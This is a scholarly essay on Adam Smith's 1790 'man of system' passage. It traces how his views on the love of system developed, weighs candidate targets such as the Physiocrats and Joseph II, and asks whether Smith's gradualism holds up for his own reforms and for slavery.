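Smith repeats some of the language of Part IV in the new Part VI. In 1759 he expects a listener who has just heard about a fine system of government to feel "some desire to remove those obstructions". In 1790 he uses the words "to remove those obstructions" about royal reformers who want to break the power of nobles, cities and provinces. He may not have remembered the earlier sentence, but his 1759 advice on how to interest indifferent people is close to what his party leaders do in 1790, when they paint their ideal system for their followers "in all the most dazzling colours".

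The circumstances are very different, though. In 1759 the audience is indifferent and the projects are as small as a road or a linen premium, while in 1790 the audience is already angry and the project is a new constitution. Love of system gives people energy, which an indifferent man may need but an angry faction does not.

Frazer thinks Smith changed his mind about beautiful systems and "came to see" them as dangerous as well as delightful. There is some evidence for this. In 1759 Smith wrote that even the weakest political speculation does some good by stirring people up, but in 1790 he wrote that a party stirred up by a plan leaves the distressed without any remedy. He also told a story that year about the emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom a rival accused, perhaps unjustly, of contemplating the universe while he neglected the Roman empire. Smith added that no speculation can easily make up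 for "the neglect of the smallest active duty". He certainly changed his mind about one of his examples. In 1759 he listed premiums for linen and woollen manufactures among the institutions that tend to promote the public welfare, but by 1776 he wanted the state to stop giving special encouragement to particular trades.

But there is stronger evidence that Smith kept his general view. He had complained about political mechanics in 1755, so he already knew the danger when he wrote about the benefits in Part IV. There he says that people can come to value the means above the end, and his example of public spirit is a notoriously harsh ruler. He reprinted all this in 1790, in the same volume as the man of system, and his preface does not list Part IV among the places where he made his main changes. He also kept using the machine comparison. In the chapter after the man of system, he describes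 the universe as an "immense machine" conducted by God. And he still allows that a statesman may need a "systematical" idea of perfect policy.

Smith seems to have held throughout that the love of system is a strong motive that can serve good or bad ends. In 1759 he was explaining why people find useful things beautiful, so he mentioned the danger only briefly. By 1790 he was writing about how statesmen should behave, and he focused on the danger. This is an inference from what he kept and what he added, since no surviving evidence shows him comparing the two passages.

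### Frazer on Burke and the beauty of systems

In Frazer's reading, the man of system is so enchanted by the look of his imagined society that he is blind to the suffering he causes in trying to create it. Part VI is better evidence that he is enchanted than that he is blind. Smith says there that the man of system ignores the interests and prejudices that oppose him, but he could do so while knowing that people were suffering. Part IV gives better support for the blindness, because Smith contrasts the wish to perfect a system with any "immediate sense or feeling" of what people go through.

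Frazer thinks Smith's own theories could have this effect on a reader. His example is Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament, a friend of Smith's and the most famous British opponent of the French Revolution. Burke had written a treatise on the sublime and the beautiful as a young man, and in 1759 he praised TMS largely for its beauty. He told Smith in a letter that earlier moralists were like Gothic architects who rested great vaults on "a single slender pillar". His review called the book "one of the most beautiful fabrics of moral theory" that had perhaps ever appeared. Frazer finds this emphasis unusual even for the period. Burke's review of a work by Rousseau in the same volume, by contrast, disputes its arguments.

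Late in 1795, when food prices were rising, Burke wrote *Thoughts and Details on Scarcity*. He opposed regulation of the grain trade, public granaries, minimum wages and payments to top up the wages of the poor. He objected partly on practical grounds, because he thought such measures would leave everyone worse off. But he also described the laws of commerce as "the laws of Nature, and consequently the laws of God". He held that feeding the poor was a duty of private charity, in which the magistrate had "nothing at all to do". On this argument, public relief would be wrong even if it worked. Frazer concludes that Burke had become, at least for a moment, a man of system himself. He adds that Smith never gave the market any authority apart from the good it did, and he imagines Smith repeating to Burke a warning he once gave James Boswell, "Your great fault is acting upon system".

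Burke nowhere says that the beauty of Smith's economics persuaded him, and he had praised the beauty of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* thirty-six years before he wrote about scarcity. He also argues from property, which he thought it was the magistrate's job to protect, and a man can hold strict views about property without loving systems. Frazer replies to the simpler explanation that Burke was just a religious man who saw God's hand in everything. He argues that a Christian still has to decide which facts of nature count as God's commands, and that few people in the 1790s would have included the market among them. This suggests Burke's view was unusual, but it doesn't show that beauty led him to it.

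Burke's case is also odd because the system he defended mostly requires governments to leave things alone. Frazer thinks Smith "turns the love of system against itself" by offering a beautiful plan that requires little action, and further protects his readers by pointing out its flaws. In *The Seductiveness of System* (2007), an earlier draft of the essay, Frazer calls the result an "anti-utopian utopia". But admirers of a plan for doing less can still refuse to modify it. Whatever Burke's motives, a magistrate who took his advice in a bad year would deny hungry people public relief that might have worked, for the sake of a system that Smith had recommended because he thought it would feed them.

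## Whom did Smith have in mind?

Smith names nobody in the paragraphs on the man of system. Scholars have proposed the makers of the French Revolution, the Physiocrats, the Emperor Joseph II and Frederick II of Prussia, and Shinohara reviews the dispute. The answer affects how broadly the warning applies. If Smith was thinking of the Revolution, he was warning against popular movements that overturn an old state. If he was thinking of the Physiocrats, he was criticising economists who shared most of his own aims. If he meant Joseph, he was complaining about reform by royal decree.

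### When Smith wrote the passage

Smith told Cadell of the new Part VI on 31 March 1789, a year after first writing to him about the edition, and on 18 November he reported that the manuscript was finished. Raphael and Macfie did not know of the November letter, which Heiner Klemme published fifteen years after their edition. They relied on Dugald Stewart, who wrote that Smith sent his additions to the press at the beginning of the winter, which they took to mean about December.

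Smith had some version of Part VI by March 1789, more than three months before the Bastille fell on 14 July. Nobody knows whether it included the man of system. Smith described himself to Cadell as "a slow a very slow workman" who did and undid everything at least half a dozen times. In March he expected to finish by midsummer, but he took almost five months longer, which left him time to add to a chapter on patriotism and faction. He also liked to correct his own proofs, so he could have changed a sentence as late as the early months of 1790. The dates make it slightly more likely that he had in mind someone he could have read about before March 1789, but they don't rule anyone out.

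### The French Revolution

Raphael and Macfie think it likely that Smith had the French Revolution in mind from paragraph 12 onwards. They suggest that the man of system may stand for the men writing a constitution for France in 1789, or for Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher whose sermon welcoming the Revolution later provoked Burke to write against it. Price preached the sermon on 4 November 1789 on the love of our country, which is also a subject of Smith's chapter. Smith already disliked Price, and in a letter of 1785 had called him "a factious citizen, a most superficial Philosopher". Most later scholars, including Smith's biographer Ian Ross, followed the two editors.

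Some of the text fits the French monarchy at least as well as the British one. Smith's discontented party wants to remodel a constitution under which "the subjects of a great empire" have perhaps lived in peace and glory for several centuries. The British, by contrast, had fought a civil war, beheaded one king and driven out another in the seventeenth century.

The evidence for Price is weaker. News of his sermon would have had to reach Edinburgh from London, and Smith would have had to revise his chapter, within the two weeks before he declared the manuscript finished. Raphael and Macfie also point to Smith's remark that France had perhaps three times as many people as Great Britain, because Price discussed the French population in an appendix. But Smith had already printed the same ratio in 1776. They also suggest that "spirit of system" may echo the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert,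 who used the phrase to disparage rationalist philosophy in his introduction to the *Encyclopédie*, but Smith had already used it himself in 1759.

Paragraph 18 is hard to explain as a response to the Revolution. On the night of 4 August 1789 the National Assembly, the elected body that had taken the lead from the king, voted to abolish the privileges of provinces and towns and many of those of the nobility. Smith describes an attack on the same privileges, but he blames emperors and kings for it. A writer alarmed by the Assembly had little reason to say that sovereign princes were "by far the most dangerous" of political speculators. Smith also says that a party that demands too much "frequently obtains nothing", and by November the French reformers had obtained a great deal.

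F. P. Lock, a biographer of Burke whose article Shinohara summarises, adds that Smith was too careful an author to pass judgment on French events while their outcome was still uncertain. This argument is not decisive, because Smith risked little by writing a passage that names no country. He may have sharpened some sentences that autumn, and people who bought the book in May 1790 probably thought of France, but he could have written the whole passage without the Revolution.

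### The Physiocrats and the freeing of the grain trade

In a 1989 essay, Istvan Hont, a historian of political thought, proposed an older French target, the Physiocrats. He argued that Smith had always objected to the way they wanted to carry out reform, and that the man of system was his final comment on them.

Quesnay, a physician at the court of Louis XV, and his disciple the marquis de Mirabeau built their programme on the surplus left after a farmer has paid his costs and provided for the next harvest. They called this surplus the net product and believed that only agriculture created one. They wanted the crown to lift its controls on grain, so that higher prices would encourage farmers to grow more, and to replace indirect taxes with a single tax on the surplus. *Adam Smith's Role in the French Revolution* (2002) explains that they expected the ordinary labourer's real wage to rise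 eventually, even though his bread would cost more. A hereditary king would make the laws, and landowners in provincial assemblies would carry them out. The Physiocrats called such a king a "legal despot" because only the natural order would limit him.

The French crown twice tried freeing the grain trade. In May 1763 a royal edict freed the movement of grain within the kingdom, and the crown soon allowed some exports as well. Fear of high prices led to riots, and the abbé Terray, who took charge of the finances in 1769, restored the controls. Turgot, a friend of the Physiocrats, became finance minister in 1774 and freed the internal trade again that September. He moved in stages, putting off exports and keeping the special rules for supplying Paris.

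The harvest of 1774 was poor, and bread became expensive. In April and May 1775 crowds around Paris seized grain and flour and often sold them on the spot at what they considered a fair price. The unrest became known as the Flour War. Turgot sent in troops, and the authorities hanged two men. In February 1776 he issued six edicts that abolished the Paris grain rules and most of the craft guilds. But he had also made enemies at court, and the king dismissed him in May. Many poor people believed that the king owed them affordable bread, and Turgot was asking them to give up that protection in a bad year in return for cheaper and steadier supplies later.

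*The Wealth of Nations* came out two months before Turgot fell from office. In it Smith called Quesnay "a very speculative physician" (WN IV.ix.28). Some doctors, he says, imagine that the body stays healthy only under one exact regimen, but people keep well on many different ones. In Smith's view, Quesnay made the same mistake about the state, which he thought could prosper only under "the exact regimen of perfect liberty and perfect justice". Smith answers that everyone's constant effort to better his own condition is a "principle of preservation" that makes up for many bad laws. If a nation needed perfect liberty to prosper, he adds, no nation would ever have prospered.

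Smith's wording about Quesnay is close to that of his 1790 portrait of the man of system. Quesnay seems "to have imagined" that one regimen would suit the state, and "seems not to have considered" what people do for themselves. The man of system "seems to imagine" that he can arrange people like chess pieces, and "does not consider" that they move themselves. Smith may only have been repeating favourite turns of phrase, but his objections to the two are very similar.

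A conversation from the summer of 1789 also supports Hont. The poet Samuel Rogers visited Smith in Edinburgh that July and recorded his opinion of Turgot, who had died in 1781. Smith thought him honest and well-meaning but ignorant of the world and of human nature, since Turgot believed that "whatever is right may be done". Smith was revising Part VI at the time, and his criticism of Turgot could also apply to the man of system.

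Hont connects this with Smith's account of European history. The Physiocrats claimed that their plan followed a natural order in which agriculture comes first. Smith agreed that a country would naturally improve its land first, then its manufactures, then its foreign trade. But he argued that Europe had developed in the reverse order, so that trade and manufactures had paid for the improvement of the land. On Hont's reading, Smith feared that forcing Europe into the natural order would damage it and might end in revolution. Hont even thinks Smith would have preferred to keep the policy of Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, who had promoted manufactures by detailed regulation. Rasmussen accepts a more modest part of the argument, that many Physiocrats wanted economic liberty all at once, whatever the obstacles, while Smith wanted it gradually.

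Hont relies heavily on Stewart, who illustrated Smith's caution by quoting an attack on the Physiocrats by the banker and minister Jacques Necker. Shinohara replies that Stewart admired the Physiocrats' economics, and even preferred their view of the special productivity of farm labour to Smith's, but rejected their theory of government, which he called "unmixed despotism". Lock adds that Stewart first read his biography of Smith aloud in 1793 and wanted to show that Smith's doctrines gave no support to revolutionary change. Stewart is therefore a poor witness to what Smith meant in 1789, and Shinohara concludes that Hont went too far.

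Smith's own opinion of the Physiocrats was also warmer than Hont's reading suggests. In the same chapter as the joke about the physician, he called their system, with all its imperfections, perhaps "the nearest approximation to the truth" that anyone had published on political economy. He credited their influence with freeing the grain trade between French provinces, which he considered a service to their country. The economist Henry Higgs, in the Liberty Fund extract *Higgs on the Influence of the Physiocrats*, says Smith sympathized entirely with the spirit of their "liberal and generous system". Stewart reports that Smith would have dedicated *The Wealth of Nations* to Quesnay if Quesnay had lived. Smith wrote that the system had never done "any harm in any part of the world" and probably never would, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he was warning against the Physiocrats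 as dangerous men. Lock similarly points out that in the 1780s no government seemed likely to put their whole plan into effect.

A letter from a Physiocrat complicates Hont's case further. Pierre-Samuel Dupont de Nemours, who had served under Turgot, wrote to Smith on 19 June 1788 and enclosed his new book. According to *Il est encore plus important de bien faire que de bien dire* (Prasch and Warin, 2009), the book defended the Anglo-French commercial treaty of 1786 against the Chamber of Commerce of Normandy. Dupont explained that some of its faults were deliberate, because he thought merchants and officials were not ready to hear that the encouragements they asked for were useless, and that too bright a light would only blind them again.

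Klein and Sautet, in their preface to *Remarks from 1809 by Dupont de Nemours on Adam Smith* (2011), find it convincing that this letter influenced Smith's contrast between the man of public spirit and the man of system. The dates fit, since the letter reached Smith between his first plan for the new edition and his announcement of Part VI. But Dupont was describing the approach of Smith's humane reformer, who fits his measures to people's prejudices. So if the letter did influence Smith, a Physiocrat helped to inspire the figure Smith admires in the passage. Smith did not need Dupont to teach him this approach, because in the second edition of *The Wealth of Nations* (1778) he had already compared an imperfect English corn law with the laws of Solon.

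### Pitt, Fox and the absolute monarchs

Lock bases his alternative on a change of setting within the passage. Paragraphs 12 to 16 describe a country with an old constitution, an empire, and party leaders who matter more than the king. Lock thinks only Britain fits. Paragraphs 17 and 18 describe a single ruler who can remake his country's constitution with little to stop him. That could not be Britain, but it could be Russia, France, Prussia, Spain or the Habsburg lands.

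For the British half, Lock names William Pitt, prime minister since 1783, as the cautious reformer and his rival Charles James Fox as the dangerous innovator. Emma Rothschild, an economic historian, also thinks of Pitt and Fox, partly because of a letter Smith wrote on 25 March 1789 to Pitt's ally Henry Dundas. George III had just recovered from an illness that had left him unable to govern. During the illness, Fox had argued that the Prince of Wales had a right to take over the royal power, and Pitt had insisted that Parliament should settle the terms. In his letter Smith rejoiced at the king's recovery and praised Pitt's firmness, propriety and prudence. Six days later he told Cadell about the new Part VI.

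Smith clearly had British politics on his mind that week, and Pitt suits the part of the moderate, since he had proposed a limited reform of Parliament in 1785, lost the vote and let the matter drop. Fox is less convincing as the leader of a party "intoxicated" by an ideal system. He had no complete plan of government, and his critics chiefly accused him of putting office before principle when he formed a coalition with his old enemy Lord North in 1783. Smith had sympathized with that coalition.

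Lock's dividing line after paragraph 16 is also too sharp. Smith begins paragraph 17 with "The man of system, on the contrary", contrasting him with the humane reformer just described, and the contrast makes most sense if both could face the same situation. Smith also mentions there what "the legislature" might want people to do, but he does not mention a king. Princes enter only in paragraph 18, as the most dangerous "of all political speculators", which implies that there are other kinds. On this reading, the man of system could be a party leader, a minister or a philosopher with a king's ear, and an absolute monarch is the worst case.

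### Joseph II

Lock's candidate for the worst case is Joseph II, who became Holy Roman Emperor in 1765. He ruled the Habsburg lands with his mother, Maria Theresa, until she died in November 1780, and then alone. These lands included Austria, Bohemia, Hungary and the Austrian Netherlands, which covered most of modern Belgium. Each had its own laws and privileges, and Joseph wanted to unite them in one state under one administration. Lock quotes the historian H. M. Scott, who says that Maria Theresa had made changes out of realism and necessity, while her son acted on principle, was impatient, and would not tolerate obstacles to his policies.

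Some of Joseph II's early decrees gave people freedoms that many wanted. In October 1781 he allowed Lutherans, Calvinists and Orthodox Christians to worship in private and opened property and public office to them. In November he ended personal serfdom in Bohemia, Moravia and Silesia, so that peasants there could marry, move away or learn a trade without their lord's consent, though they still owed him labour. He closed several hundred monasteries that he considered useless and spent much of their wealth on new parishes.

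Other decrees offended the people they were meant to benefit. In 1784 Joseph II ordered burial in sacks, with a reusable coffin whose bottom opened over the grave, to save wood and hasten decay. The public was so angry that he withdrew the order within months. The plan was a sensible way to save timber, but he had not considered what a funeral meant to the family.

In Hungary Joseph refused to be crowned, because the oath would have bound him to respect the kingdom's constitution, and in 1784 he had the crown taken to Vienna. That year he made German the language of administration in place of Latin and gave officials at most three years to learn it. In 1785 he ended personal serfdom there as well. He replaced the counties' self-government, through which the nobles ran local affairs, with ten districts under his own commissioners. To prepare a general land tax, he ordered a survey that included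 the estates of the nobles, who were exempt from tax. His tax law of February 1789 for the Austrian and Bohemian lands let many peasants keep 70 per cent of what their land yielded and divided the rest between the state and the lord, who would lose his claim to their labour. The lords protested that they could not run their estates without that labour.

In the Austrian Netherlands, Joseph offended the clergy by founding a state seminary at Louvain in 1786, where all future priests had to study. On 1 January 1787 he replaced the old courts and provincial councils with new courts and nine districts under royal officials. The province of Brabant had a charter of 1356, the Joyous Entry, which every ruler swore to keep and which released his subjects from obedience if he broke it. The Estates of Brabant, the assembly of clergy, nobles and towns, refused to grant taxes, and Joseph's governors in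 Brussels suspended the decrees that May. In June 1789 Joseph annulled the charter and abolished the assembly. A small army of exiles invaded from the Dutch Republic in October, and the Austrians abandoned Brussels in December.

By then Joseph was also at war with the Ottoman Empire, and Hungarian counties were refusing him recruits and grain while some nobles sought help from Prussia. At the end of January 1790 he revoked his Hungarian reforms, except those on religious toleration, serfdom and the parish clergy. He also sent the crown back to Hungary. He died on 20 February. His brother and successor, Leopold II, dropped the land tax and recovered the Netherlands by the end of the year.

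Nearly every item in paragraph 18 matches this record. Smith's princes reduce the authority of the nobility, take away the privileges of cities and provinces, and find hardly anything wrong with a constitution except that it obstructs them. He calls them "imperial and royal reformers", and in 1789 very few European rulers held an imperial title. Joseph had been quarrelling with Brabant for more than two years when Smith announced Part VI, and Lock notes that British publications reported his reforms widely. Smith finished the manuscript before the Austrians left Brussels and before Joseph revoked his Hungarian reforms, so he wrote without knowing the outcome.

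Joseph fits Smith's description least well in his motives. Smith says that such princes "consider the state as made for themselves", but Joseph called himself the state's servant and wore himself out working for it. In temperament he is closer to the man of system in paragraph 17, who loves a plan, than to the self-regarding prince in paragraph 18. The Hungarian nobles who opposed him were defending self-government, but also their tax exemption and their power over the peasants. Smith allows for this in paragraph 10, where he says that an order's attachment to its privileges may be unjust and still useful.

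### Which readings fit together

Frederick II, whom Rothschild suggests, is a weaker candidate than Joseph. Frederick had died in 1786, and he hardly fits a passage about breaking the nobles' power, because he relied on the Prussian nobility for his officers and protected their estates. Smith also refers openly to "the late King of Prussia" later in Part VI, in a list of commanders who lacked the Duke of Marlborough's coolness, so his discretion here is easier to understand if he meant a living emperor. Lock does not exclude a secondary reference to Frederick, because Smith writes of princes in the plural.

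Lock thinks the passage has a hidden subject, but Sturn (2023), in *The Greatest and Noblest of all Characters*, suggests that Smith might have left out names because he was cautious about contested political events and because he expected the same arrogance to recur in many forms. The second reason fits the rest of Part VI, where the prudent man and the proud man are also general types. It also fits the events of the 1780s. In May 1788, for example, Louis XVI's ministers tried to strip the French high courts of their power to obstruct royal edicts, which is just what Smith accuses princes of doing. Sturn thinks readers who identify the man of system only with the planner of a twentieth-century command economy also make the type too narrow.

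The readings conflict only if each claims to have found the one person Smith meant. Shinohara observes that Hont and Lock both arrive at an absolute ruler, since the Physiocrats wanted a king whom no other body could check. The Physiocrats also had a complete plan, while Joseph had both a plan of his own and the power of such a king. Smith had known the Physiocrats and their ideas since the 1760s, and he could read about Joseph in the newspapers while he was writing. Most likely, his quarrel with Quesnay shaped the objection in paragraph 17, Joseph was the most prominent living example behind paragraph 18, and British party politics and perhaps the news from France influenced the paragraphs on faction. The evidence for Joseph is the strongest because the details and dates fit, but it is circumstantial, since Smith does not say whom he meant in any surviving letter.

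## Does Smith's warning count against reform, including his own?

Smith criticised reformers who impose an ideal plan, but he had a plan of his own. *The Wealth of Nations* attacks Britain's whole commercial policy and recommends "the obvious and simple system of natural liberty" instead. It also proposes changes to the laws on inheritance, apprenticeship, taxation and schooling. If the 1790 warning covers every ambitious reformer, it covers Smith. A warning against disturbing established privileges also raises a moral problem, because it may protect people who hold them unjustly.

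### Smith's own plans

Dugald Stewart wrote of Smith's "love of system" and recalled, in a passage Sturn quotes, that Smith's judgments in conversation tended to be "too systematical, and too much in the extremes". Rasmussen counts "system" and related words at least 116 times in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* and 193 times in *The Wealth of Nations*. In Smith's published works they appear about four times as often as "liberty". The count proves little, since many of these uses refer to systems Smith opposed.

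His proposals are better evidence. Smith wanted the state to stop supporting any church, the East India Company to close, and Britain and America to share one legislature. The philosopher Samuel Fleischacker, whom Rasmussen quotes, calls these ideas "quite unrealistic, not to say visionary" for their time. AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* calls Smith's ideas about the colonies "radical policy proposals".

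Smith's boldest proposal was a union with the American colonies. In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*, he suggested that Britain offer seats in Parliament to each colony that left the rebel confederacy. A colony would pay British taxes, gain the same freedom of trade as Britain, and send more members as its contribution grew. Smith wrote that the British constitution "seems to be imperfect without" such a union. He expected that in little more than a century American taxes might exceed British ones, and that the seat of the empire would then move across the Atlantic. He sounds like a man of system when he says that the main difficulties lay in "the prejudices and opinions of the people" on both sides of the ocean.

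But Smith wanted the colonists to join by consent. He thought their leaders were fighting to keep their own importance, so he proposed to give them "a new and more dazzling object of ambition" in British politics. He warned that any blood shed in forcing the colonies to submit would be the blood of fellow citizens. In the terms he used in 1790, he was trying to make the legislature's push agree with the colonists' own principle of motion.

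Smith also separated what he thought best from what he thought possible. He thought most British people would gain if the country gave up its colonies, but that even "the most visionary enthusiast" could hardly propose this with serious hopes of success, because no nation had ever done it and the governing classes would lose too many offices. Nor did he insist, as a man of system would have, on a wider scheme for taxing and representing the whole empire, which he called, at worst, "a new Utopia".

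### Is there a science of legislation?

Rasmussen defends Smith more broadly, arguing that Smith did not believe in a universal science of political economy and that prudence guided his politics. He borrows a distinction from d'Alembert between a "systematic spirit", which observes carefully and draws conclusions from the facts, and a "spirit of system", which reasons down from first principles. He thinks Smith had at most the first. Smith mocked Epicurus, for example, for wanting to explain everything "from as few principles as possible".

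Smith's phrase "the science of a legislator" is a problem for this reading. He said the legislator's deliberations should follow "general principles which are always the same". He used the phrase while discussing retaliation against foreign duties. If France puts high duties on British goods, Britain may sensibly do the same to French goods, but only if this is likely to make France back down. Smith says that judging the likelihood belongs less to the legislator's science than to the skill of "that insidious and crafty animal", the politician. So he thought the science existed but could not tell a government what to do in every case.

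Rasmussen replies that Smith mentions such a science only twice, and that any unchanging principles would have to be very loose, closer to advice on good writing than to rules of grammar. His best example is primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits all the land. Smith thought it reasonable in the feudal age, when a landlord had to defend his estate by force and dividing it would have exposed each part to attack, but absurd in his own day, when those conditions no longer held.

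Rasmussen also tries to explain why Smith never wrote his promised book on the principles that should underlie the laws of all nations. Smith held that justice forbids whatever an impartial spectator would resent as an injury, but Rasmussen points out that people in different societies resent different things. Ideas of honour and property vary, and Smith even excused the killing of infants among very poor hunting peoples. Rasmussen agrees with Fleischacker and Charles Griswold that the book was impossible.

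The conclusion is too strong. Smith refused to excuse the same practice in Athens, although he knew that long custom had made it acceptable there, even to philosophers. He was judging the Athenians by a standard they did not share. He seems to have thought that circumstances can change what justice requires, which is compatible with there being some general principles of justice.

Even if Smith had no universal science, that would not settle whether he was a man of system. A ruler can draw up a plan for one country and still force it on everyone there, as Joseph II did, while a believer in universal principles can be patient. Smith faults the man of system for insisting on his whole plan at once and against all opposition, so the best evidence is how Smith wanted to carry out his own reforms.

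The system of natural liberty will not appear by itself, because privileged groups will defend their privileges, but Sturn argues that experts cannot install it "by technocratic fiat" either. A government that imposes liberal principles from above makes the same mistake as one that imposes any other plan. Sturn recommends what economists call second-best reform, the best improvement available when some obstacle rules out the ideal. Smith's treatment of taxes is an example. If Britain taxes its own soap, he thinks it reasonable to put an equal duty on foreign soap, so that the two compete as they did before. A strict believer in free trade would refuse the duty and leave British soap-makers at the disadvantage the tax created.

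Removing a restriction can harm some people while it frees others. A liberal might object that it moves nobody about and only allows people to move themselves. This is true of the merchant who wants to import silk. But the weaver who learned his trade under the old law loses his living through no choice of his own, and Turgot's reform of the grain trade took away a protection that poor people relied on. The freedom may be worth having, but the people who lose by it still have reasons to resist.

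### Free trade by slow gradations

In 1776 Britain kept out many foreign manufactures by high duties or outright bans. Smith wrote that if Parliament removed them all at once, cheaper foreign goods might arrive so fast that "many thousands of our people" would lose their ordinary work. He thought the disorder might be considerable but would probably be much less than people imagined.

Smith argued that free imports would hardly affect most manufacturing workers. The makers of woollens, leather and hardware, who employed the most people, already sold much of their output in Europe without any subsidy, so they could compete with foreigners at home too. Silk would probably suffer most, and linen next, though much less.

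Smith thought those who did lose their jobs would find others. After the Seven Years' War the government discharged more than 100,000 soldiers and seamen at once, about as many as the largest manufactures employed. As far as he could learn, the number of vagrants hardly rose, and wages fell only in merchant shipping. He expected manufacturing workers to adapt more easily than soldiers, because they were used to steady work and could often move to a similar trade. The capital that had employed them would also remain in the country and employ as many people elsewhere.

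This last argument is too optimistic by Smith's own account. He says soon afterwards that a ruined manufacturer could find another use for the money he spent on materials and wages but would lose heavily on his buildings and tools, so some of the capital would be gone. The comparison with soldiers is also weak for silk, because the soldiers scattered among many occupations, while many silk weavers lived close together in Spitalfields in London and would have been looking for work in the same place.

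Discharged soldiers also had a legal advantage, since they could practise any trade in any town. For other workers, the Statute of Apprenticeship closed many trades to anyone who had not served the required years, town corporations excluded outsiders, and the law of settlements let parishes send poor newcomers away. Smith wanted to remove these barriers so that a displaced weaver could look for work in another trade or another town.

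He gives no timetable, but his argument suggests an order for the reforms:

1. Parliament stops creating new protections, because each one is hard to remove later without causing fresh disorder.
2. It repeals the laws that prevent workers from changing trades and moving to other towns.
3. It gives manufacturers "a very long warning", so that they do not put more money into buildings and tools that will lose their value.
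4. It lowers the duties "by slow gradations".

Even at the end of this process, Smith would keep some restrictions. He supported the Navigation Act, which reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships, because it kept up the supply of sailors the country needed for its defence. He also accepted import duties that matched a tax on the same goods produced at home.

Smith's reasons for going slowly in 1776 differ from those he gives in 1790. In 1790 he predicts that a reformer who ignores people's motives will cause extreme disorder. In 1776 he expects only moderate disorder from sudden free trade, but still recommends delay, out of "humanity" towards the workers and an "equitable regard" for the owners. He thinks people who have arranged their lives around a bad law deserve time to adjust, even if the country could survive a sudden change.

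Smith was more worried about the colonial trade, because the monopoly had drawn so much British capital into it. He compared the trade to a blood vessel swollen beyond its natural size, in which even a small blockage could endanger the whole body. He wanted to open it gradually, and left the details to "the wisdom of future statesmen and legislators".

Smith also doubted that reformers would ever win completely. He wrote that manufacturers had become like "an overgrown standing army" and could intimidate Parliament. In 1765 silk weavers had attacked the Duke of Bedford's London house after he opposed higher duties on foreign silk, and Parliament banned foreign silks the next year. Smith was too pessimistic in the long run, since Britain had removed nearly all its protective duties by 1860.

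One part of this programme does not fit the advice of 1790. To make free trade bearable for workers, Smith wanted to "break down the exclusive privileges of corporations". But in his attack on royal reformers, he lists taking away "the privileges of cities" among the things arrogant princes do. He could have replied that a town's right to govern itself differs from a guild's right to stop a stranger from earning a living, and that only the guild's right injures anybody. He does not make this distinction in Part VI, where the humane reformer respects established powers and privileges in general.

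### Privileges that shelter oppressors

When Smith published the 1790 edition, slave owners had established powers in Britain's Caribbean colonies, as did lords over their serfs' labour in much of central and eastern Europe. Smith's humane reformer moderates such abuses when he cannot abolish them "without great violence", and he does not force people he cannot persuade. A slave might fairly object to the reformer's patience with slave owners.

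Smith hated slavery. He wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that fortune "never exerted more cruelly her empire over mankind" than when she put African nations in the power of European slave traders. He also thought slave labour the most expensive of all, since a person who can own nothing will eat as much and work as little as possible. But he did not expect owners to act on this argument. He says that men love to domineer and dislike having to persuade their inferiors, so they generally prefer slaves wherever the law allows it and the crop can bear the cost.

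His remark on the Quakers of Pennsylvania, who had recently resolved to free their slaves, is even less encouraging. Smith inferred that they could not have owned many, since they would never have agreed if slaves had made up a considerable part of their property. On this view, the humane reformer's main method, persuasion, works best where little needs to be reformed.

Smith even thought that slaves were better off under an arbitrary government than under a free one. In the chapter on colonies, he explains that a magistrate who protects a slave interferes with the owner's property. In a free colony the owner sits in the assembly or votes for its members, so the magistrate dares not offend him, but an official who answers only to a distant king can risk doing so. Smith cites the emperor Augustus, who stopped a rich Roman from feeding a slave to his fish and ordered him to free all his slaves.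 Under the republic, Smith says, no magistrate had enough authority to do this. So by his own account, the weakest people in a state sometimes need the protection of a ruler whom the great orders cannot resist.

Smith's history of Europe contains a milder version of the same thought. After the fall of Rome, the great lords plundered the towns and ruled their tenants as petty princes. Kings feared the lords too, so they granted towns their own magistrates, walls and militias, and Smith approved of the order and liberty that followed. He also thought royal encouragement helped serfdom gradually disappear in western Europe. Rasmussen notes that Smith praised the absolute monarchies that came after the feudal age because they enforced justice over lords who had been almost continually at war.

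This does not quite make Smith an admirer of kings who broke the nobility by decree. In *Book III, Chapter 4* (AdamSmithWorks), he says that commerce and manufactures "gradually introduced order and good government" in the countryside. The lords began to spend their rents on luxuries instead of armed followers, and gave up their power without meaning to. The kings who helped the towns were pursuing their own interest and had no plan for society. But the change took centuries, and many generations of serfs died before it reached them.

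### How far can Smith answer?

Smith's best reply comes from his theory of justice. In Part II he says that force may restrain injury but may not compel kindness, and he repeats at the start of the section on benevolence that "force ought to be employed" against violations of justice. A slave owner injures a particular person every day, so a government that stops him is doing its ordinary duty and needs no ideal plan.

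This is a good answer for slavery, but it becomes dangerous if applied widely. Smith also called the apprenticeship laws a violation of a poor man's "most sacred property", his own labour. If every violation of natural liberty justified immediate force, a government could rightly have abolished the whole mercantile system in a day, and any man of system could describe his plan as justice. Smith avoided this by advising slow change even for laws he considered unjust. The answer therefore needs a line between injustices that a government must end at once and those it may phase out, but Smith never drew one. The most plausible line would depend on how badly people suffer while they wait. Phasing out a duty on silk makes buyers pay too much for a few more years, but phasing out slavery may leave some people enslaved for the rest of their lives.

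Smith could also say that moderating an abuse is different from accepting it. His humane reformer moderates what he "often" cannot abolish without great violence, so presumably he abolishes whatever he can. This defense helps where partial measures bring real relief, such as a law against killing slaves. But the owner and the reformer negotiate the pace of change without the slave. When the House of Commons debated ending the slave trade in April 1792, Pitt's ally Henry Dundas had the word "gradually" added to the motion, which then passed by 230 votes to 85. British ships carried on the trade legally until 1807. Historians still argue about whether an immediate ban could have passed, but the Africans on those ships suffered far more from the delay than its supporters did.

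Finally, Smith objects to how the man of system reforms, which is by imposing an entire ideal government. A statesman who wants to end slavery and leave everything else alone does not fit that description. This reply is weaker where the abuse supports the rest of society. In a sugar colony, slavery determined who owned property, who worked, who voted and what the courts enforced, so nobody could end it without changing those arrangements too.

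Smith's replies therefore do not cover a society whose lawmakers are themselves the oppressors, because persuasion will probably fail there and lawful authority will not act. They also do not cover a society whose victims have no say in what "the people can bear", because a reformer there may mistake the prejudices of the powerful for the limits of the whole population.

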